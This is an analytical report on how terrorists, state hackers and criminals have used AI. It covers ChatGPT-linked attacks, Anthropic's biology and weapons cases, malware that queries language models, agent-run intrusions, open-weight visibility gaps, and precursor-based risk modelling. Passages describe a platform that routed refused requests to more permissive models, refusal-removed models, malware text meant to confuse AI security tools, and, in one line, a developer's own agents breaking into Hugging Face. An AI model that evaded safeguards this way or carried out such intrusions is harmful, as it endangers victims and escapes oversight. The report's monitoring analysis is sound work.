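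All three cases involve ChatGPT, a closed product. Tech Against Terrorism's headline totals do not separate open-weight models from closed ones, so it is unclear from them how many of the 30 or more cases involved a model running on the attacker's own computer. The number may be low, but the records are also biased toward commercial chatbots, because a company can hand over a suspect's conversations, while a private model leaves traces only on the suspect's devices, if at all. If investigators discovered nine in ten uses of a commercial chatbot but only three in ten uses of a private model, the records would show three commercial cases for every private one even if attackers used both equally often.

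The recorded cases are also mostly far below catastrophic scale. The 30 cases involved 70 deaths, a little more than two per case. But attacks can reach catastrophic scale with conventional weapons. Breaking Defense compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which it says killed 5 people, with the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. It attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could improve.

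This comparison is a good reason not to watch only for biological plots. It is weaker as evidence about AI. Better information may have made the Oklahoma City bombing deadlier, but the bombers got it from military training, printed manuals and a novel, decades before chatbots could have provided it.

### What AI companies see

Reports from companies that run closed models offer the closest available view of what people might be doing with open ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five biology cases, which the company believes are the first any private firm has published about potential biological weapons work on its own platform.

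In the first case, a safety filter blocked a May 2026 request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. In the second, a researcher spent weeks planning bird flu experiments, but the filters confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In the third, a much stronger model took about an hour to draft a user's complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The filters target known weapons with catastrophic potential, so they mostly let through the work in the last two cases, which involved venoms and toxins.

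None of this shows that anyone was planning an attack. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* refers to "several potential plots", but also reports that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, biosecurity director David Stiefel sensibly warns against dismissing the findings or overreacting to them. He also calls Anthropic's wider report clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. That is true of its cyber and weapons cases, but the biology cases show only that researchers doing risky work want the best models and will break access rules to get them.

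Anthropic also looked at 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This gives some idea of the background, since most biological work was harmless even among users the company had reason to watch.

These reports may be a poor guide to misuse of open-weight models. The users probably differ, since people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to avoid a company's servers. Safeguards can also push the most sensitive requests to other models, where the company can't see them. In the first case, the platform's developer built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse, and later redirected biology questions to more permissive models before Claude received them. Anthropic could then see the harmless requests more easily than the dangerous ones.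 If such requests move to private copies of open-weight models, reported misuse could fall while actual misuse rises.

### Would terrorists choose a refusal-removed model?

Adam Hadley, the executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, argues that terrorists' preference for ordinary tools should increase concern about AI models that run on private hardware with their refusals removed. Terrorists tend to choose technology that is cheap, accessible, simple and easy to adapt, and sceptics often cite this to explain why advanced AI will not transform terrorism. Hadley responds that such a model has all of these qualities and is also hard to detect.

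CSIS is more sceptical, expecting AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Failed experiments use up terrorist groups' scarce resources and can expose their networks, so they usually stay with methods they trust. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or poor organisation, which AI cannot eliminate. CSIS therefore expects AI to make low-level attackers somewhat more competent, but does not expect a dramatic increase in sophisticated attacks.

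Hadley makes a good case that these models are suitable, but the known attackers used ordinary chatbots, which apparently gave them enough of what they wanted. Criminals who tried running open models found them slow and weak, and such criminals generally have more technical skill than someone planning a shooting. The strongest open-weight models are also too large for home computers. Hadley accepts this, but points out that one person with the right equipment could offer a model with its refusals removed to everyone else as an online service. Such a service would be easier to use than a private copy, but its operator could keep logs or cooperate with the police.

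Much of the disagreement disappears when each kind of attack is considered separately. For shootings and simple bombings, CSIS is probably right that AI mostly speeds up what attackers could already do, though small gains in competence could still lead to many deaths if enough attackers benefit. Past preferences are a weaker guide for biological weapons, because they partly reflect most groups' lack of the necessary expertise. A group that ignored biological weapons when they seemed impossible might reconsider if a model made them seem practical. The laboratory trials of 2025 did not show that models had made them practical, but extremists could believe that they had and try anyway.

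### When silence means something

Hughes and colleagues make a good argument that if AI had given criminals a major new ability, someone would be selling it on criminal forums, and others would be writing guides or offering support. Earlier criminal innovations produced such markets. None had formed around AI by mid-2026, which is a reason to doubt that AI had transformed hacking among ordinary forum members.

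The argument doesn't extend to mass violence, because someone planning a massacre has much to lose from attention and, unlike a fraudster selling a method, nothing to gain from customers. The Cambridge researchers acknowledge that even for crime, open forums reveal little about invitation-only groups, major criminal organisations or people who talk only in private. Anthropic says that in biology, an openly stated wish to cause harm is often a sign that the person is not very sophisticated.

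A fall in discussion is just as ambiguous. Posts about using AI to write articles for spam websites peaked early and then steadily declined. Hughes and colleagues think the decline may reflect successful adoption, since people had shared their methods, found what worked and had less to discuss. Monitoring can also drive people elsewhere, and the researchers note that some communities may have moved to Discord, Telegram or YouTube. If posts about a dangerous use suddenly stopped, observers would need to look for the same users on other platforms before concluding that interest had faded.

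Court cases are more reliable than posts, but they come later. The charge sheet in the Delhi case appeared about six months after the bombing. Hadley adds that arrests and prosecutions can reflect conduct from years earlier, and that they cover only cases that led to a charge. By the time a court describes how an attacker used an open-weight model, that model may have had several successors.

### Repeated working use by skilled people

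The most informative change would be repeated accounts from people with relevant skills who have used a model successfully. They can judge whether it solved a real problem, whereas beginners often mistake a confident answer for a correct one. The accounts should come from different people working on different tasks, since many forums and news reports can repeat a single story. They should also describe failures and corrections, which are harder to invent than a success.

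Anthropic describes a conventional weapons case in which a group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude as a small engineering team, with one writing guidance software, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. This was one of six weapons cases in Anthropic's report. In the four that involved developing weapons, the users already had expertise in the hardware. Skilled people are therefore already using closed models for weapons work, although this group had no proven operational device.

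The evidence for open-weight models is much weaker. In one of the other weapons cases, a researcher in China connected targeting software to a self-hosted model on an internal network while also using Claude. The case shows that weapons developers can use both together, but it does not show how much the self-hosted model contributed. Several similar cases in which a self-hosted model did the main technical work would be a serious warning, and the same pattern in biology would be even more serious. For every AI-assisted plot, police could record which model the suspect used, where it ran and which step it helped with.

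Closed-model companies could also publish how many banned users try to return. The operator of the covert platform for life scientists regained access to Claude within days of being banned, which suggests that the alternatives were not good enough. If determined users stopped coming back, an open-weight model might now meet their needs, although better detection of new accounts might also explain the change.

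## AI in documented malware and intrusions

Recovered malware and investigated break-ins show what attackers have done with AI, beyond what criminals say about it in forum posts. Most of the public evidence comes from security companies and AI developers. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which investigates intrusions and monitors abuse of Google's closed model Gemini, has published a series of reports on the subject since January 2025. The cases in these reports have grown more serious, from malware that used a model to generate simple commands to intrusions that AI agents largely ran. Few of the cases involve open-weight models, but Google can see misuse of Gemini far more easily than use of a downloaded model.

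### How analysts infer AI's part in an attack

The clearest evidence of AI use in malware is code that contacts a model. Some malware contains the model's name, an API key and the prompt, which anyone with a copy can read. Analysts can be almost certain which model the developer meant to use, but not that the malware ever worked. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, a program designed to use Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software will not recognise it. In the samples Google examined, the developer had disabled the rewriting function.

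Coding style is weaker evidence that malware was written with AI. Chatbots tend to write tidy code with long explanatory comments and sometimes invented details. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes CANFAIL, malware that suspected Russian hackers used against Ukrainian organisations. Its comments label blocks of code that do nothing, and Google infers that the hackers had asked a model for harmless filler to hide the malicious parts. Investigators can rarely identify the model from such traces. The traces also become less informative as more programmers use AI, and an attacker can remove most of them by deleting the comments.

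The operator of a closed model also has logs that link requests to accounts. According to the February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), an unidentified group used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account details. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group target all of those accounts with phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or running malware. Logs can show an attacker's aims in detail, but the company needs other evidence to learn what the attacker did next.

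Investigators sometimes also gain access to a server that attackers rented or hijacked. They may find the instructions given to AI agents, records of what the agents did, or the model itself. This can be the most complete evidence, but only if investigators find the server before the attackers wipe it.

| Evidence | Confidence that attackers used AI | Confidence about which model | Confidence about how much it helped |
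|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls in the code | Very high | Very high | Low, unless the malware appears in a real attack |
| Style of the code | Moderate to high | Very low | Low |
| A provider's logs | Very high | Very high | Moderate |
| Recovered servers | High | High if the model or its logs survive | High if the logs survive |

These ratings are rough, but they explain why two equally confident headlines about AI in an attack may rest on very different evidence.

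### Four levels of uplift

An "AI-enabled attack" can mean anything from a phishing email that a chatbot corrected to a break-in that AI agents carried out. A scale based on what the model did in the attack separates these cases.

| Level | The model's job | Who could do it without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speeds up routine work, such as research, translation and debugging | The same attacker, more slowly |
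| 2 | Supplies commands or code to malware while it runs | A competent programmer, in advance |
| 3 | Finds a new vulnerability and helps to exploit it | A specialist |
| 4 | Runs several stages of an intrusion through agents | A skilled team |

A higher level does not always mean more uplift. Malware that queries a model may help an attacker less than a chatbot used to fix code, even though it sounds more advanced. A programmer could usually have written the same commands into the malware beforehand. Levels 3 and 4 matter most for catastrophic misuse because at those levels AI replaces skills and labour that few attackers have.

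Most publicly documented cases are at level 1. In February, Google reported that government-backed groups from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia were using AI to save time on research, phishing and programming, but that it had not seen them gain any ability that fundamentally changed the threat. By September, its chief analyst, John Hultquist, told reporters that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" (ITPro, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). If Hultquist is right, another level 1 case has almost no diagnostic value.

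### Malware that consults a model

The first malware that Google saw querying a language model in a live operation used an open-weight model. In June 2025, Google found the Russian government-backed group APT28 using this malware against Ukraine. Google calls it PROMPTSTEAL, and Ukraine's computer emergency team calls it LAMEHUG. It posed as an image generator while querying Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, for commands to collect documents and information about the infected computer. It then ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers.

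APT28's use of PROMPTSTEAL was a real state operation, but the uplift was probably small. Collecting files is routine work for a government hacking group, and APT28 could have written the commands itself. The group used Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, probably with stolen access tokens, rather than running the model privately, so Hugging Face could have cut off its access. An open-weight model gives attackers full privacy only if they also control the computer it runs on.

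PROMPTSTEAL was one of five malware families in a table that Google published in November 2025. A simple count of these families can be misleading. Google had seen only three of the five in real operations. One of those three, FRUITSHELL, contained text meant to confuse AI-based security products but did not use a model to attack anything. Another, QUIETVAULT, stole login credentials and then used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more, so the model it used varied by victim.

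The remaining two were experimental. Google judged that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a device or network. PROMPTLOCK was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment, and it ran on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. The security company ESET announced it in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware, but researchers at New York University turned out to have built it as a prototype. Google's table lists PROMPTLOCK as a proof of concept but omits its university origin.

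PROMPTLOCK showed that an open-weight model could drive ransomware, but it was not evidence that criminals had tried this or intended to. Analysts should count new malware as misuse only if they find a victim, a link to a known group, or some other sign that its developer meant to use it.

Later examples relied on Gemini. HONESTCUE uses it to generate code that downloads and starts a second piece of malware. Google suspects that one person or a small group with modest technical skill made HONESTCUE, probably as a proof of concept. PROMPTSPY, which ESET discovered, runs on Android phones. It sends Gemini a description of the screen, and Gemini returns the taps and swipes needed to reach a goal. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing the malware in its official app store.

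Little of this malware can spread. PROMPTFLUX tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared folders, but nothing in these reports spread between organisations as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) mentions an AI-assisted exploit for the messaging app WeChat that could spread from one compromised contact to another. WeChat has more than a billion users, so real attacks of this kind would be much more worrying than another program that gets commands from a model.

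### The first zero-day

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a vulnerability before the software's maker has a fix. This one let someone with a valid username and password bypass the second login check in a popular administration tool. Well-known criminal groups had planned to use it against many targets at once. Google found the exploit and alerted the tool's maker, and doing so may have prevented the attack.

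Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used AI to find the flaw and turn it into a working exploit. It does not believe they used Gemini, and the model remains unknown. Google bases its assessment partly on the style of the code, which contained many textbook explanations and an invented severity score. It also points to the type of flaw, a mistaken assumption in the program's logic. Conventional scanning tools tend to miss such flaws, but the best language models are increasingly good at spotting them.

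The exploit's style is good evidence that a model wrote much of it, but little evidence of who found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a chatbot to write the code. The flaw is a logic error, which makes AI discovery more plausible, but human researchers find logic errors too. The case therefore belongs at level 3, with more confidence about AI's role in writing the exploit than in finding the flaw. The exploit also needed a valid password, which limited what it could do by itself.

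Statistics on all vulnerabilities offer another way to look for change, and they don't require identifying the model each attacker used. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit vulnerabilities, and which types they find. But defenders search for vulnerabilities too, so a rise in discoveries could mean that software is becoming safer, more dangerous or both.

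### Intrusions run by agents

Attackers used AI agents in major intrusions before Google first reported a zero-day exploit built with AI. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. This was a level 4 case with a closed model, and Anthropic could describe it because the requests had passed through its service.

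In May, Google described a suspected Chinese group that used agent tools against a Japanese technology company and a large East Asian cybersecurity platform. One tool kept a record of possible weak points and chose on its own which scanning program to run next. Another searched for vulnerabilities and checked that they were real. This case partly meets level 4 because the agents acted with little supervision, but Google described only the search for a way in. Google did not identify the model.

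In a September case reported by ITPro, a criminal seeking money broke into an organisation's cloud system, then gave an AI coding chatbot a simple prompt and a set of prepared instructions. In less than six hours, AI agents planned, built and ran a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials from other organisations. They fixed errors as they went and changed internet addresses without the attacker's help. ITPro does not name the model, so readers cannot tell whether a company's safeguards failed or there were none.

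The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a broader move from basic prompting to groups of autonomous agents. Mancini (2026) reports in The Hill that attackers now use such systems to monitor software updates, work out which flaw each update fixes and build an attack on it. Epoch AI's Firefox test had shown that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could do this kind of work, but Mancini does not report which models the attackers used.

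In its announcement, Google declared that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and that the threat had reached "Stage 5", in which models carry out several parts of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Stage 5 is therefore less autonomous than the slogan suggests. Hultquist added that the attacks exploited unfixed problems faster and on a larger scale, and did not depend on groundbreaking methods. Google was also promoting its own AI security product, so its individual cases deserve more weight than its slogans.

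The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI's own, and no criminal was directing them. The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can carry out a real intrusion, but it does not belong in this series, which counts attackers' use of AI, because it was a developer's loss of control rather than misuse.

### Why open-weight models are hard to see

Sorting the main cases by type of model shows how small the public record for open-weight models is.

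| Case | Level | Type of model | What is known of its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | 2 | Open-weight | Live operation against Ukraine |
| PROMPTLOCK | 2 | Open-weight | University prototype |
| PROMPTFLUX | 2 | Closed | Under development |
| HONESTCUE | 2 | Closed | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | 2 | Closed | Google disabled the resources behind it |
| QUIETVAULT | 2 | Depends on the victim's tools | Real operations |
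| CANFAIL | 1 | Unknown | Live operations against Ukraine |
| Zero-day exploit | 3 | Unknown, probably not Gemini | Google may have prevented its use |
| Claude espionage campaign | 4 | Closed | Live operation |
| Six-hour credential theft | 4 | Unknown | Live operation |
| UNC6508's private model | Unclear | Open-weight | Live operation |

PROMPTFLUX, HONESTCUE and PROMPTSPY all called Gemini, and Google reported on all three. Attackers may favour Gemini because it is cheap and easy to reach, but Google is also unusually able to detect programs that contact its own service. Anthropic similarly publishes cases involving Claude. No company can monitor people who run Qwen or GLM on their own machines to a comparable degree.

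This visibility bias varies with the kind of misuse. If malware contains a request to a model, any analyst with a copy of the malware can see the request, whether the model is open or closed. An attacker who uses a private model to write phishing emails or look for vulnerabilities may leave nothing but stylistic traces. Agent-run intrusions fall in between, because the victim may notice unusually fast activity on its network but have no way to identify the model behind it.

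Using a closed model can also expose an attacker's other secrets. An Iranian state-backed group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the server controlling its malware and the key that encrypted its messages. Google used this information to disrupt the group's operations. If the group had used a model running on its own computer, Google would not have seen the script.

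The best-documented case of an attacker choosing privacy involves UNC6508, an espionage group linked to China. Ticong reports that Google suspects the group of installing an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had broken into, where the victims would be paying for the computing and no AI company could monitor the requests. Google had previously traced UNC6508's attacks on North American research organisations to 2023, and some had gone unnoticed for over a year. Neither Ticong nor ITPro names the model or says what it did, so the case can't be placed on the scale.

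UNC6508's method leaves one trace that investigators could count. Attackers who lack the powerful graphics processors that the strongest models need must rent or steal access to them. ITPro describes a separate case from April in which an intruder used hijacked cloud accounts to run AI workloads on costly processors at the victim's expense. Cloud companies could publish how often they find language models running on stolen computing power, and which models. Some of these thieves will only want free computing power, so each report should also record what the model was doing. The count would still miss attackers who own or legally rent their hardware.

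Saxe expects open-weight models to let attackers find zero-days "in the shadows" and build reliable exploits for them. Fine-tuned copies could also run long romance and investment scams with little supervision. If Saxe is right, most of the preparation will not appear in public reports, but a lack of reports is not itself evidence of preparation. Attackers must use an exploit to cause harm with it, and enough large attacks would become visible even if nobody could identify the models behind them.

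### Did GLM-5.3 change anything?

On 6 October 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in a post titled *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that the most alarming predictions were failing. He quotes and revisits that argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, many people treated it as a new kind of weapon that would destabilise society in the wrong hands. GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had since reached a similar level, yet more than a month after its release there was little public sign that much had changed. Lambert concluded that even if Mythos had been released with open weights in April, it would have sped up existing trends without a sudden jump in risk. Blanco adds that Lambert saw the lack of serious attacks as weakening the case for banning open models.

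One strength of the argument is that it compares a prediction with what happened, which is rare in public debate about open-weight models. Another is that it fits what is known about attacks. For example, the Firefox exploit that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 could copy files from a user's computer only after the user visited a malicious website.

The weakness is the short period. Lambert's post came a little under six weeks after the release of the weights. Suppose serious attacks using GLM-5.3 happen independently at an average rate of λ a month. The probability of seeing none in T months is

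P(0) = e^(−λT).

The probability of seeing no attacks in T months falls to 5% when the monthly rate λ is about 3/T, so this is the highest rate compatible with zero attacks at 95% confidence. Six weeks is about 1.4 months, which gives a limit of roughly two serious attacks a month. Even if the public had learned of every attack immediately, the evidence could not rule out about 25 a year.

Detection is far from perfect. If the public learns of only a fraction d of the attacks and of the model's part in them, the limit becomes 3/(dT), which rises to about 21 attacks a month when d is 10%. Reporting delays make the early weeks even less informative. Google observed HONESTCUE in September 2025 and described it about five months later, in February 2026. With the same delay, an attack using GLM-5.3 in September 2026 would become public around February 2027.

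The lack of reported attacks supports Lambert's view, but how strongly depends on how many attacks become public. Suppose the warnings imply one serious attack a month and Lambert's view implies one every ten months. If every attack becomes public, the chance of seeing none in 1.4 months is 25% under the first hypothesis and 87% under the second, which favours Lambert's view by a factor of about 3.5. If only one attack in ten becomes public, the chances rise to 87% and 99%, and the factor falls to about 1.1, which is almost no evidence for either view.

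Another problem with Lambert's conclusion about April is that restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start, as Fasano and colleagues point out. Defenders had months to prepare, so a quiet September does not show what would have happened if criminals had received the same abilities in April, when defenders were unprepared.

The predictions were also harder to test than Lambert suggested. Lambert quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said that Mythos Preview would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had said only that the fallout from similar models spreading "could be severe". Neither statement included a date or a number of attacks, so six quiet weeks could not refute either.

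A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in late October became known as "Black October". It included flaws in the software platform GitLab and PHP2Shell, which affected PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers found the PHP flaws during audits with OpenAI and Google models, so in this case closed models helped defenders first. By 26 October, attackers had successfully used PHP2Shell against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

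On 29 October, TechCrunch reported that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions. Losses above $1 billion would meet the financial threshold for catastrophic scale. Lambert cautions that such thefts are a poor guide to new dangers because cryptocurrency companies have a long history of them. The suspected theft also shows why d can be low even for a very large loss. The public hears about the missing money at once, but may wait months to learn whether the thieves used AI, and may never learn which model they used.

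In a second post, on 30 October, Lambert largely stood by the original argument but was more nervous about it. Lambert doubted that "fine" was the right word for what was coming and expected an expensive change in how the industry maintains software. This revision is sensible, because the flood of disclosures is evidence of a serious cyber problem but does not show that GLM-5.3 caused it.

By 5 December, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about 99 days, or 3.3 months. If no serious attacks have been publicly attributed to the model by then, the upper limit on their rate falls to about 0.9 a month, or 11 a year, assuming perfect detection. If only one attack in ten comes to light, the limit is about nine a month. Ruling out a rate of even one serious attack a year at the same confidence would take three years with perfect detection and no attacks. Attackers will probably have moved on to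 stronger models long before then.

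## Whether small harms come before large ones

The public record contains few serious attacks that relied on an open-weight model, and none known to have been catastrophic. This is reassuring only if minor misuse usually comes before catastrophic misuse and gives warning of it. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes that assumption when it treats biological and cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes. Safety engineers have argued over a similar idea since the 1930s, and their experience with factories, refineries and nuclear reactors helps show when small events can be used to predict large ones.

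### The accident pyramid

In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers drew these numbers as a pyramid with the major injury at the top. In 1969, Frank Bird, who also worked in insurance, examined about 1.75 million accidents and found a similar pyramid, with 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged only property and 600 near misses for each serious injury.

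The ratios of minor accidents to deaths do not show that cutting minor accidents would cut deaths in proportion, although many companies concluded that they did. Suppose that 330 people trip in a factory, 29 of them bruise themselves and one falls into a machine. Repairing the floor would prevent the major injury along with the minor ones. If a boiler explosion caused the major injury instead, the ratio would be the same, but repairing the floor would not prevent the explosion.

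Heinrich's description was narrower than the popular version. It covered similar accidents to the same person, so the cause stayed the same and the severity depended on luck. The safety engineer Fred Manuele could not find Heinrich's original records and argued that serious injuries often have different causes from minor ones. A 1998 study by Saloniemi and Oksanen found that fatal accidents in Finnish construction tended to be more frequent when other reported accidents were less frequent. Under-reporting could explain some of that pattern, but it would also make the count of minor accidents useless as a warning.

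BP's Texas City refinery is the standard example of a misleading safety record. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The year before, the refinery had reported the lowest injury rate in its history. That rate mostly reflected everyday accidents such as slips and falls, which have little to do with the risk of overfilling a tower.

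Other, smaller events at the refinery were better warnings of an explosion than the ones managers were counting. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, the same vent system had been involved in eight serious incidents over the previous decade, two of them fires. In most of the unit's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid in the tower had risen abnormally high. BP did not investigate those start-ups as near misses.

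### How nuclear regulators track precursors

Nuclear regulators look for precursor events, which are smaller incidents or near misses that share part of their causal path with a much larger accident. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The study's engineers broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller, observable events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. A fault tree works backwards from the accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with one failure and branches according to whether each safety system works.

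The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used such trees since 1979 to score real incidents. For each incident, analysts estimate the probability that the reactor core would have been damaged, given what had already gone wrong. If an incident leaves two safety systems working, and these would fail with probabilities of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the score is 1 in 1,000. The commission counts an incident as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it scores at least 1 in 1,000. Minor injuries to workers, however many there are, don't count toward the score because they don't make core damage more likely.

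The accident at Three Mile Island shows how valuable a true precursor can be. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and they found the problem in time. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could damage the core, but the warning did not reach operators elsewhere. Eighteen months later, a similar sequence at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted about half of the reactor's core there.

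Small events are a warning of large ones only when they share a causal path, and the warning is stronger when fewer steps on that path remain. A catastrophe involving an open-weight model requires intent, a capable model, the absence of safeguards, skill and materials, and a way for the harm to spread. Analysts can sort misuse incidents by how many of these conditions they already meet.

| Incident | Conditions it shares with a mass attack | Conditions still missing |
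|---|---|---|
| A fraudster writes phishing emails with a refusal-removed model | Absence of safeguards | Nearly everything else |
| Criminals use an open-weight model to break into one company | A capable model, absence of safeguards, some skill | A way to spread, and probably intent |
| AI-written malware spreads between organisations until a coding error stops it | All but intent, possibly | Working code, and perhaps intent |
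| A group with an open-weight model tries to make a biological weapon and fails | Intent, absence of safeguards | Skill or materials, and a way to spread |

Ten thousand incidents like the one in the first row would be weaker evidence about the risk of mass harm than a single incident like the one in the last row. With invented numbers, if the group in the last row has a 10% chance of later overcoming its technical problems, and the result would then have a 20% chance of reaching many victims, the probability of catastrophe is 2%. Few signals from everyday crime could justify an estimate that high.

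Jackson and colleagues caution that this method needs to be adapted for AI, because it assumes that engineers can list the ways a system might fail. Misuse makes this harder because attackers choose their methods and can switch to a path that nobody has drawn on a tree. They also learn from failure, so a failed attempt may make the next one more likely to succeed, unless the police intervene first.

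### How severity is distributed

Even when small and large events share a cause, they need not come in order of size. In 2013, Clauset and Woodard published an analysis of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007. Among attacks that killed at least 10 people, the number of deaths roughly followed a power law, in which the frequency of attacks with x deaths is proportional to x^(−α), with α about 2.4. The chance that such an attack kills at least x people is then

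P(at least x deaths, given at least 10) = (x/10)^(−(α − 1)) = (x/10)^(−1.4).

For 1,000 deaths, this gives 100^(−1.4), or about 1 in 630. Across 100 such attacks, the chance that at least one kills 1,000 people is 1 − (1 − 1/630)^100, or about 15%.

| Deaths | Chance for one attack that kills at least 10 | Chance of at least one in 100 such attacks |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 | 1 in 10 | Over 99.9% |
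| At least 100 | 1 in 25 | 98% |
| At least 1,000 | 1 in 630 | 15% |
| At least 10,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 0.6% |

The exponent is uncertain by about 0.1, which considerably changes the estimates for the largest attacks. With an exponent of 2.3, the chance that at least one of the 100 attacks kills 1,000 people rises to about 22%, and with 2.5 it falls to about 10%. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people. Clauset and Woodard put the chance of at least one attack that large during the whole period at between 11% and 35%.

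A distribution like this does not guarantee a gradual build-up. If attacks are independent and the distribution stays the same, the deadliest of 100 attacks is as likely to be the first as the last. Smaller attacks will usually come before a very large one, but only because they are so common, and they do not show that a very large attack is next.

The choice of distribution makes an enormous difference. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, describe a standard insurance model in which total losses are the sum of the losses from a random number of events:

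X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of events up to time t and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, the losses follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. Suppose that attacks killing at least 10 people averaged 35 deaths, as they would under the power law above, but that deaths beyond the first 10 followed an exponential distribution. The chance that one of these attacks killed 1,000 people would then be less than one in a million billion, compared with 1 in 630. An analyst who had seen only small attacks could easily fit the wrong curve and rule out the event that mattered most. Carpenter and colleagues go on to use a more general model for this kind of risk.

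Separating the number of events from their size also shows what a count can detect. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break down the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity.

They judge that AI-assisted planning will probably make attacks more frequently attempted and more likely to succeed. They call an increase in severity only a "realistic possibility", because physical barriers to carrying out an attack remain. These judgements cover only the direction of change, and they depend on violent groups getting access to capable systems.

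If Kempkey and colleagues are right, AI should produce more small attacks before it produces much larger ones, and a count of attacks would give some warning. Doubling the number of attacks that kill at least 10 people from 100 to 200 would raise the chance of one killing 1,000 from 15% to 27%. But if AI instead made large attacks relatively more common, so that the exponent fell from 2.4 to 2.2, the chance would rise to 33% with the number of attacks still at 100, and the count would give no warning.

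Measuring the exponent would not solve this problem quickly. With 100 attacks, the typical error in the estimate is about 0.14, so a real fall of 0.2 could easily be mistaken for chance. One of the largest attacks might happen before analysts had enough data to be confident. Kempkey and colleagues also say that the danger could be significantly higher than they assess, particularly for biological terrorism, about which the record of bombings and shootings provides very little evidence. Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for inferring future risks only from past experience.

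### Aum Shinrikyo, the anthrax letters and the 2017 cyberattacks

Several warning signs preceded Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway. In the early 1990s, the cult released what it hoped were deadly biological agents in and around Tokyo several times, apparently without making anyone seriously ill. Neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings in 1993, but only years later did scientists identify anthrax, of a harmless strain, in samples from the site. These failures showed intent, money and persistence, but an observer who knew about them might have concluded that the cult was incompetent.

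On 27 June 1994, the cult released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people and making hundreds ill. This was a precursor in the strict sense, because the same group used the same agent against the public. Chemists identified the sarin within days, but the police suspected a local man who had raised the alarm and whose wife was gravely injured. Later that year, investigators found traces of sarin production near the cult's compound, and a newspaper reported the discovery on 1 January 1995. The police were preparing raids when the cult attacked the subway on 20 March, killing 13 people and seriously injuring about 50 more, which made the attack catastrophic in scale. For most of the almost nine months between the two attacks, the police did not know who was responsible for the first.

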